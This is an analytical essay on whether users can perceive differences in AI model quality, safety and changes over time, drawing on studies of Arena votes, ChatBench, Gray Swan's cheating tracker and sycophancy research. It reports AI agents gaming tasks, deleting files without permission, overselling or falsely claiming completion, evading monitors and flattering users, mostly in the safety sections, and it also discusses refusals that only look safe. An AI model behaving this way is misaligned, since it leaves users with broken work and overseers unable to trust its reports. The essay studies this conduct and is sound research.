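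Some of the answers the study classed as "low accuracy" may have been incomplete or debatable rather than wrong, because the category included answers that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes". The AI's clearer writing may also have made up for weaker content. In a separate test, people rated how well they understood the AI's answers at about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the doctors' answers.

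Trained evaluators don't always agree about errors either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators labelled beginner, advanced and expert compared physicians' advice on medicines with ChatGPT's. At every level, they preferred the physician's answer in at least 97% of 70 comparisons. But beginners reported factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, advanced evaluators in 33% and experts in 56%. Agreement about which answers contained errors was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, compared with 0.94 for the preferences, where 1 is perfect agreement. When one source is much better than the other, people can apparently agree on which is better even if they disagree about the errors in the worse one.

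Experts and other readers can also differ about tone, which is supposed to be easier to judge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had experts and crowdworkers assess replies to people who described personal troubles. For 48% of the replies that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% figure depends partly on how many crowdworkers read each reply, because a larger group is more likely to contain one dissenter. Still, it is a reason for caution about votes on warmth, such as those for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

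None of this shows how much of the experts' advantage comes from knowledge and how much from effort. The graduate students who re-judged Arena's votes knew more and put in more effort than the original voters. An ordinary user who spent five minutes checking each answer might close part of the gap.

### When people use the model to solve a problem

People who can't judge a single answer might still benefit from a stronger model. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) randomly assigned 650 online workers to either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, both labelled only "AI Chatbot". Each participant answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, three alone and nine with the chatbot, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. On the nine chatbot questions, half the participants had to try each question alone first, while the others could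 ask the chatbot straight away.

GPT-4o led by 25 percentage points when the models answered the questions on their own. When people answered the same questions with a chatbot's help, GPT-4o's lead fell to 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who tried the question themselves first.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed these data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. By their measure, GPT-4o alone answered 71% of the questions correctly, Llama alone 39%, and people alone 55.5%. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points when people used them. After adjusting for question difficulty and participants' ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 points and Llama by 16, with overlapping margins of uncertainty. People therefore benefited from using Llama even though it scored lower alone than they did.

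Riedl and Weidmann found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, but Chang and colleagues found that they did worse in mathematics. The two analyses probably conflict because of how GPT-4o was tested alone. It did much better in mathematics when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues' comparison let it write freely, as it would for a real user.

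To find where the models' ability was lost, Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a user got a question wrong with a model's help, even though the same model had answered it correctly in all 50 trials on its own. There were over 300 such cases with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama.

| What the model told the user | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
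| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In most of these cases, then, the user never received a correct answer, so she can't have rejected one. In 69% of the cases with GPT-4o, her first real prompt was not a close copy of the question. Many users asked a related question or left out something essential. For example, a user asked which of four numbers does not round to 500 might ask the model only how to round to the nearest hundred. Both models can explain that, so the stronger one has no chance to do better.

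Users also made up for some of the weaker model's failures. On 44% of the questions, people working with Llama were more accurate than Llama alone, while people working with GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone on 15%. Sometimes a user's prompts led the model to an answer it almost never found by itself. At other times the user spotted the model's mistake, which happened especially often with Llama. The gap between the models therefore shrank, because users lost some of GPT-4o's accuracy and corrected some of Llama's errors.

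Some people were much better than others at working with a chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann estimated separate scores for how well each person solved problems alone and with a chatbot, and the two scores correlated at only 0.34. People whose prompts took account of what the chatbot knew and needed to be told did better with it, but not significantly better alone. The researchers caution that this may partly reflect well-written prompts, whether or not the user was thinking about what the chatbot knew. Skill at working with the chatbot also helped more on questions the chatbot could answer, so skilled users would probably see a larger difference between a strong and a weak model than the average user does.

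Being able to ask follow-up questions also seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with an explanation but couldn't reply to it. People did better when the advice was right, but on every question where it was wrong, they did worse than people without advice. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they could have made by always knowing whether to trust the AI or themselves. In *ChatBench*, by contrast, people improved even on questions the chatbot couldn't solve alone. The tasks and models also differed, so the conversation may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

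*ChatBench* can't show whether users noticed how strong their model was. At the end, participants said whether the chatbot had been helpful and whether they had seen it make mistakes, but each had used only one model and had nothing to compare it with.

### When professionals use the model at work

Reports can vary a lot in quality, unlike answers to multiple-choice questions, which are either right or wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks such as analysing an experiment or evaluating suppliers' contracts. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 models, assigned at random. Professionals with at least five years' experience graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

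On analysis and writing tasks, the average grade was 3.5 without AI and 4.3 with it. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. Their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model), and the best models averaged more than 6. But among people who used a model, the average grade stayed at about 4.3 regardless of the model's training compute. People improved on the weak models' work by more than half a point, but those using the strongest models handed in much worse work than those models produced alone.

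The estimated slope of this flat line was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% range of roughly −0.33 to +0.27. A modest benefit from stronger models is therefore possible, but one as large as the half-point gain in the models' own work would not fit the data well.

Merali concludes that people made the best models' work worse. If so, they did it at their own expense, since many could have doubled their pay by submitting the model's draft unchanged. People who could tell that the draft was better than their own version would have had a strong reason to leave it alone. But the participants may never have seen a draft of the whole task. Like the users in *ChatBench*, they may have given the model only part of the task or asked for help with single steps.

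A stronger model could still save time, and Merali reports that tasks took 8% less time for each year of progress in the models. However, this estimate includes the people without AI, whom Merali counted as using a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the benefit of having any AI at all. Among AI users only, tasks took about 6% less time for each tenfold increase in compute, but the uncertainty ranges from 16% less to 6% more. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether stronger models made people faster. It also doesn't show whether people noticed a stronger model, because the average helpfulness rating, 3.58 out of 5, combines all 13 models.

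In translation, stronger models did improve people's work more. In an earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, again with one of 13 models or none. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators as for more skilled ones.

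The difference is probably because a translator can paste in the whole text and get back a finished draft. The text contains most of the necessary information, so the translator can't easily weaken the request by leaving something out. A consultant has to explain the client, the purpose and the available data, and then decide which parts of the answer to use. This is a guess from comparing two experiments, which also differed in their participants and models.

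### Better work without a better impression

The most direct test of whether users notice a stronger model varied the model and its description separately. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 people and gave each of them one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, or a weak, medium or strong version of Claude. Each person first read a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they would be using, a third about a stronger one, and the rest about a weaker one. They then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

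The quality of the finished work depended on the real model. Stronger models led to better results, mainly on the two writing tasks, and the description made no significant difference. (One image generator drew all the pictures, so the first task gave the models little room to differ.)

The description clearly affected people's impressions. Before using the model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 among those who had read about a weaker one. After three tasks, the two groups' ratings were closer but still differed. This change alone doesn't show that people were learning how good their model really was, because high first ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise anyway.

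In a more direct test, people who had produced better work did not raise their opinion of the model significantly more than others did. On a standardised scale where 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, the effect of quality was −0.01 on ratings of usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 on ratings of intelligence. Whether the model had met people's expectations had a much larger effect, 0.47 and 0.50 respectively. People who felt more capable by the end also thought better of the model.

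This doesn't prove that users can't judge quality, for two reasons. First, GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Errors in the grades would make any real link between quality and participants' impressions look weaker. Second, the model's strength accounted for only about 7% of the variation in quality, so even a participant who judged her own results perfectly would have had weak evidence about which model she was using.

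Morabito and colleagues suggest that users' results may not match their impressions of a model because the model produces much of the work, whatever the user thinks of it. In their writing tasks, as in translation, a user could benefit from a stronger model without recognising that it was stronger. In *ChatBench* and the consultants' tasks, the result depended more on how the user described the problem and which parts of the answer they used, and much of the stronger model's advantage did not carry over to the final result.

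Even when the result improves, the user sees only the message she wrote, not the one she would have written with a weaker model's help. She can compare her message only with what she expected, and in this experiment her expectation came partly from the description she had read.

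## Can users see differences in safety?

People in the writing tasks could at least read the finished message, but a harmful act by a model may leave nothing for the user to see. When a model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, the user is unlikely to follow every step and mostly sees the agent's final report, which may be false. Other faults are visible but make the model more pleasant to use, so users have little reason to object to them.

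### How many tasks a user would need

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of them measures cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look done without doing it properly. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person who assigned the task would have seen only the extra space.

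The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of 20 models, at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for SpaceX's Grok 4.7.

Suppose a user wants to find out for herself which of two models cheats more. She gives both the same kind of work and counts the cheats. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% standard, she needs about

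n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs of each model, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs in which she notices a cheat. If she notices only one cheat in ten, both shares shrink to a tenth. The numerator then falls about tenfold and the denominator a hundredfold, so she needs roughly ten times as many runs.

| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) compared with | Runs per model if she notices every cheat | Runs per model if she notices one in ten |
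|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | about 16,000 | about 166,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | about 340 | about 3,500 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | about 120 | about 1,300 |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | about 8 | about 150 |

The formula is unreliable for very small numbers. An exact calculation raises the 8 in the last row to 13, but a user could still detect the difference in that row within days. Someone who delegates ten tasks a week would need more than a year to distinguish Astra from Fable if she noticed every cheat, and more than 13 years if she noticed one in ten.

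These figures also assume that she never raises a false alarm. If she noticed one real cheat in ten, and wrongly suspected cheating in 2% of the runs where she had noticed none, comparing Astra with Fable would take about 33,000 runs per model. The comparison could also rank the models wrongly. If users noticed all of Astra's cheats but only a tenth of Fable's, they would count cheating in 0.8% of Astra's runs and 0.41% of Fable's. They would wrongly conclude that Astra cheats more, and more runs would only make them surer of it. Nothing suggests that these two models differ in this way, but any comparison based on what users notice favours the model whose cheating is harder to notice.

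Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to test whether agents would cheat, so they are not a sample of ordinary use. If only one in ten of a user's tasks offered a similar temptation, she would again need about ten times as many runs. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Fable, but only users whose work resembled that one scenario would see it cheat, and they would see it constantly.

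### Agents that report success

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but for some failures the true share is probably low. Checking an agent's work can take a long time. In one week of sessions on its site, Arena counted an average of 16.5 tool calls per session and roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session. To be sure of the result, a user would have to read all of it or test it thoroughly, which might take as much work as doing much of the job herself.

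Sometimes an agent's report on its own work discourages the user from checking it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for two behaviours in SWE-chat, a set of real coding sessions. In overselling, the agent suggests that its work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. In monitor evasion, it weakens oversight or review of what it does. A language model judged the sessions and found severe overselling in 1.8% and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. At that rate, someone with one session every working day would see severe overselling about once every 11 weeks. The data can't show which models oversell most, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

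Overselling can make a worse agent look better. Imagine two agents that each fail at 10% of their tasks. One admits every failure, while the other admits half and reports the other failed tasks as finished. A user who relies on these reports will see a 10% failure rate for the honest agent and 5% for the dishonest one. She may discover the hidden failures later, when a program crashes or a colleague finds a gap in a document, but she may not connect them with the agent.

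Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check either. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted an action as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope, and it had not prompted any model to cheat. It found the cases with an automated monitor it built, which read all of each model's reasoning and actions. The institute refined the monitor several times but still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cheating. Ordinary users have no such monitor and seldom have the patience to read a full record.

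People who look for false reports do find them. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with a group of agents, sometimes trying to provoke failures, and wrote up eleven cases. In several, an agent said it had completed a task when the computer's state showed otherwise. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and some deception. The list can't show how common deception is because it includes only incidents that someone discovered, and the most successful deceptions are the most likely to be missing.

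### Flattery that users like

Sycophancy needs no concealment. The user reads every word of it and may like the model better for it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied this with advice about personal conflicts. In two experiments, participants received responses from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model rated its responses higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. The effects appeared across a broad population, which is evidence against the idea that only vulnerable or technically naive people are susceptible.

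Being less willing to make peace isn't always a sign of worse judgment, since a person who has been treated badly may have nothing to apologise for. But a model that sides with every user will also side with those who are in the wrong. The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people were less willing to repair the conflict, though the analysis was exploratory and doesn't establish the cause. If they are right, the main fault in the advice was an omission, which is harder to notice than a false statement because readers would have to think of the other person's side themselves.

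People may rate a sycophantic model highly even when they recognise the sycophancy. Surge AI's evaluators noticed more of it in GPT-4o than in GPT-5, yet chose GPT-4o slightly more often. Some people probably recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway. Others may take it for an accurate judgment of their good sense and so not notice that it is flattery.

Enough observations will eventually show which model has fewer rare failures, provided that users notice the failures equally well in both. More votes don't correct for sycophancy, because they only measure more precisely how much people like it. If users prefer the sycophantic model in 55% of comparisons, a million votes will give a result very close to 55% and rank the wrong model first.

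### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

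OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The comparison covers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried this update seemed to like it. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none that could block a release measured sycophancy.

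OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new version at length. Some said this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. Like tasters in a discrimination test, they had noticed a difference without being able to identify it.

OpenAI had favourable numbers from users, but some experts felt uneasy about the update. It followed the users and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The users' reactions were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then tested it partly with the same kind of rating. If those ratings reward agreeable answers, they would do so in both training and testing. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first statement,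 in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is a single case, reported by OpenAI, which made the mistake and gives no figures for the A/B test. We also don't know how often its experts have had a bad feeling about a model that turned out to be fine. But OpenAI changed its procedure in response, and now says it will hold back a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looks good.

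User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the problem once everyone had the update. This is consistent with the favourable A/B test, because such a test averages many users' reactions. A single flattering answer is pleasant, and if most users were slightly more pleased while a few had alarming conversations, the average would go up. After a public release, those few can post what they saw, and others can check whether the model responds to them the same way.

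### Arena's Alignment Index

An alternative is to examine what the model did instead of asking the user what she thought of it. Arena, whose rankings began with votes, does this in its Alignment Index of October 2026. According to Arena's help page on Agent Mode, where people give an agent their own work to do, the index relies on records of these sessions and not on votes between two answers. It counts three kinds of failure:

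- **Unauthorised action:** the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts, such as an instruction she never gave.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims that a task is complete when it isn't.

Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations generally did better. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks that they hadn't. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300, which would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1.0% from one of 1.8% with 80% power. No individual user could do that. Agent Mode assigns models to sessions at random, so differences between models shouldn't simply reflect who chose them or for what. The index depends on decisions about which sessions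 contain a failure, and the help page doesn't explain who or what makes them.

Arena's separate index of how well agents work still counts users' reactions. Two of its four signals are how often users confirm that a task is done and whether they praise the agent more than they complain. An agent that falsely reports success could do well on both. If the user believes the report, she clicks the button to approve, and the task counts as completed. The same session should count against the agent in the Alignment Index. Arena calls this behaviour "bluffing" and found it less common than leaving part of a job undone.

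The Alignment Index and Gray Swan's test rate Grok 4.7 very differently. Arena lists it among the highest-scoring models in its index, alongside GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but in Gray Swan's test it cheated in half of its runs and came second to last. Both results could be correct, because Gray Swan's scenarios give agents a chance to cheat and everyday tasks may seldom do so. The two also count different things, since an agent can exploit a flaw in a scoring system without overstepping the user's permission or lying about the result. Arena's labelling may also miss cheats that Gray Swan's tests would catch. Telling Grok from Astra takes eight to thirteen runs in Gray Swan's scenarios, but a user with ordinary tasks might need far more.

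Arena also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. It sells evaluations based on its users' feedback to AI developers and other businesses, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena announced new funding at a valuation of $3.1 billion on the day it published the index. Its commercial interest is a reason to want independent checks of the index, though it is not evidence of bias.

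### What users do notice

Users easily notice a refusal, since they don't get what they asked for. They also notice rudeness and errors that break something they need. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. The largest named category, with 43% of reports, is overeagerness, in which an agent does more than the user wanted. Another 17% involve destructive actions. Many people evidently notice small problems too, since 41% of the reports describe no real damage and only 3% describe severe harm.

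Far fewer reports concern failures that leave everything looking fine. Tampering with tests accounts for 1.2%, gaming a performance measure for 2.4% and hidden backdoors for 0.4%. These failures may be rarer, but it's impossible to tell from the collection because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. The reports are also unverified, and a language model sorted them into categories. The published ones come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, where many users are programmers or follow AI closely, so ordinary users would probably catch fewer of the technical failures.

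People also react to what they see while an agent works. In Arena's sessions, most users began by handing over a whole job, but after the first response, users took back control far more often than they gave the agent more freedom. A model that visibly oversteps will annoy them, so their judgment should be somewhat useful for detecting obvious overreach, but much less useful for detecting false reports.

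### Does caution look like safety?

Refusals are easy to see, so they may influence which model a user thinks is safer more than anything else does. Suppose one model refuses 5% of her harmless requests and another refuses 1%. She would need about 280 requests to each to detect the difference, compared with 3,500 runs to distinguish Astra from Fable if she notices one cheat in ten. She might well conclude that the first model is safer. But a model that often refuses requests could still behave dishonestly during a task.

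They may still go together in practice. Among three recent models in Gray Swan's tracker, those that resisted misuse better also cheated less. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a cheating rate of 0.8%. The corresponding figures were 2.3% and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Three models from two companies are too few to establish a link. The misuse tests also measure whether safeguards withstand deliberate attacks, which users can't observe when a model declines a harmless question.

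A newer Arena ranking shows that even a genuine refusal can mislead users. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times. The models worked as agents on computers cut off from the internet, and another AI system judged whether they had helped. On average they complied in about 15% of runs, from 3.6% for the most careful model to 44.2% for the least. In 29.5% of cases, the model took some action before refusing, so a user who read only the final message would have seen a refusal.

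The model's first step was more informative. When it started by using a tool, it went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when it first responded in words. Visible hesitation was therefore a good sign in this test, though part of the gap is unsurprising because many of the responses in words were presumably already refusals. Over five attempts at the same request, the average compliance rate rose to 28.8%, so a user who saw one refusal could easily have got a different result on another try.

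Cautious wording is different from refusal, and it may not make a model seem safe at all. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers trusted an answer less when its explanation sounded unsure, whether or not the model had reason to be unsure. Users may therefore trust a model that claims it finished a check more than one that honestly says it could not. A firm tone is no better a guide, because agents in Arena's sessions usually sounded firm when they objected to what a user wanted, but rarely held their position once the user pressed them.

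## Do users notice when a model they use changes?

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day has to compare today's replies with her memory of last month's, without a second answer beside them, and often nobody tells her whether anything has changed. The name on the screen isn't a reliable guide, because a provider can put a new model behind an old name, or keep the model and change its standing instructions, the time it spends reasoning or the machines it runs on. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared ChatGPT's underlying model in March 2023 with the one in use that June and found that its behaviour had changed on several tasks (as described in a study of Arena votes by a different team, Chen and colleagues).

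Public complaints about a model resemble the answers in a same-different test. The service has either changed or stayed the same, and users either report a change or don't. As with the lemonades, correct reports are weak evidence that users notice changes unless we also know how often they report a change that never happened.

| | Users complained | Users did not complain |
|---|---|---|
| The service changed | Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025 | Resellers that serve a cheaper model under the advertised name |
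| The service stayed the same | Arena voters who grew harsher towards 17 of 18 fixed models | The 18th model, which showed no significant rise in harsh votes |

Arena votes stand in for complaints in the bottom row, because outsiders can rarely be sure that a commercial chatbot stayed the same.

### Real faults that users noticed

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude reported that its answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted the text of answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and from Sonnet 4 for just over a week. The third, a compiler error, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two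 weeks. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the routing fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September, affected only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and grew worse from 29 August.

A fault that affects so few requests is hard to detect from the quality of answers alone. If it raised the rate of bad answers from 10% to 20% for 16% of requests, the overall rate would rise only to 11.6%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would require checking about 5,900 answers from before the fault and 5,900 from during it. But some of Claude's answers contained odd characters or broken code, which a user could recognise at once. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that developers were widely sharing examples by late August.

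Anthropic's internal checks had missed the faults, and it identified them only after many reports from users. The reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Users were right that something was wrong, but many guessed the wrong cause. Some suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality to save computing power or had secretly changed its models. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

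Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's record of its own reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The agent became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
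- On 16 April, it told the agent to write no more than 25 words between steps and usually no more than 100 in its final reply. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had announced the first change in the product, so users who said Claude Code felt less intelligent may have been reacting partly to the announcement. But Anthropic had also measured a slight loss of intelligence in its own tests, which supports the users' reports. Most users kept the lower setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change.

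The instruction to write less had passed weeks of internal testing, but broader testing later found a 3% drop on one test. If that meant the model went from completing 70% of tasks to 67%, a user would need to try about 3,800 tasks before the change and 3,800 after it to detect the loss, but the change lasted only four days. She could easily have noticed the shorter messages, but that is a difference in style. Anthropic also released a new model on the same day, so she would have had trouble telling the effects of the instruction from those of the new model.

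Anthropic began to investigate in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. It credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the problems. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed the records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims but that the symptoms match closely. Saved records let her compare the agent's past and present behaviour directly, which people who rely on memory can't do.

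According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI acknowledged complaints about GPT-5.5 in its programming agent, Codex, in May 2026 and said a day later that it had fixed two issues that could explain them.

### Complaints without a clear cause

An earlier wave of complaints about Codex, in autumn 2025, is harder to classify. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full-time and had all its employees use the same setup as customers. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one behind a steady decline. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found two stray line breaks in the text sent to the model, which did not affect its performance.

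Part of the decline came from how people used the product. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, and performance falls each time this happens within a session. More sessions were being summarised this way. Users were also connecting more external tools, and simpler setups did better in OpenAI's tests. So a customer could have got worse results from an unchanged model because her projects had grown.

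When users complain that a model has got worse, sometimes nobody outside the company can tell whether it changed. In November 2026, over 60% of more than 1,200 voters in a poll by the website Android Authority said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). The voters were readers who chose to answer after the site had covered claims that Gemini was getting "dumber", and the poll had no independent measure of quality. Some of the Reddit users whose complaints prompted the poll also said they could see virtually no difference between Gemini's premium tiers, although Google charges more for the higher ones.

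### Harsher votes on models that did not change

Measuring false alarms requires keeping a model fixed for months and having people judge it without knowing which model it is. Arena did this unintentionally, because many of its models were either dated versions that their makers promised not to alter or open-weight models published once. Chen and colleagues selected the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were of this kind, excluding 23 names, such as "claude-1", that could refer to a changing model.

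They then compared votes on the same pair of models at different times. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from all causes combined. The average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose for all 14 between those periods, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

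Voters still preferred the same models. In 2024, when they cast 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% range for its total change that year runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. (The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes and mostly early models.)

These two results fit a simple account in which a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below her threshold. If the quality of the better answer follows a bell curve, the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% corresponds to a threshold that moved up by

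z(0.233) − z(0.155) = −0.73 + 1.02 = 0.29

standard deviations. Voters could distinguish the models about as well as before, but they had become harder to satisfy. Sensory scientists would call this a change in response bias rather than in sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations by repeating the analysis on narrower sets of votes.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
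|---|---|
| All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Votes between any two changes to Arena's voting page | 1.03 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The easy prompts address the possibility that people asked harder questions. Answer length matters because a company can give a fixed model new instructions or a lower output limit, which would usually change how much it writes. Comparisons of votes by the same person show that the rise didn't come only from harsher people joining the site. But newcomers were already harsher before their first recorded vote, so they must have formed at least part of their standard elsewhere.

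Chen and colleagues propose that people judge a model against everything they have seen in the category, so a model that doesn't change looks worse as others improve. Over these 15 months, Arena's models improved so much that a typical one from the end would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start. Yet people rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. The effect seems to build slowly, since voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model.

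We can't tell from the votes whether people raised their threshold or read more carefully and noticed more flaws. The data also contain no prompts, so the questions may have become harder in ways not reflected in the difficulty labels, and a "voter" is a network address that several people may share. The study differs most from everyday complaints in that Arena's voters didn't know they were judging the same model, so they never said it had got worse. But a subscriber whose standards rose this fast could easily conclude that her model had declined. In *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying user describes a "honeymoon phase" after each release, followed by slow decline. Either rising standards or gradual cost-cutting by the company would produce this experience.

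A provider can separate the two by keeping some reference models fixed. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted it from the change in the model's own pairs. If rejections rise from 17% to 24% in a model's own pairs and by 6 points in the reference pairs over the same months, a change in the model can explain only 1 point of the rise. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall. Without the correction, a company would have concluded that 17 of its 18 unchanged models had got worse.

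### Changes that users are unlikely to notice

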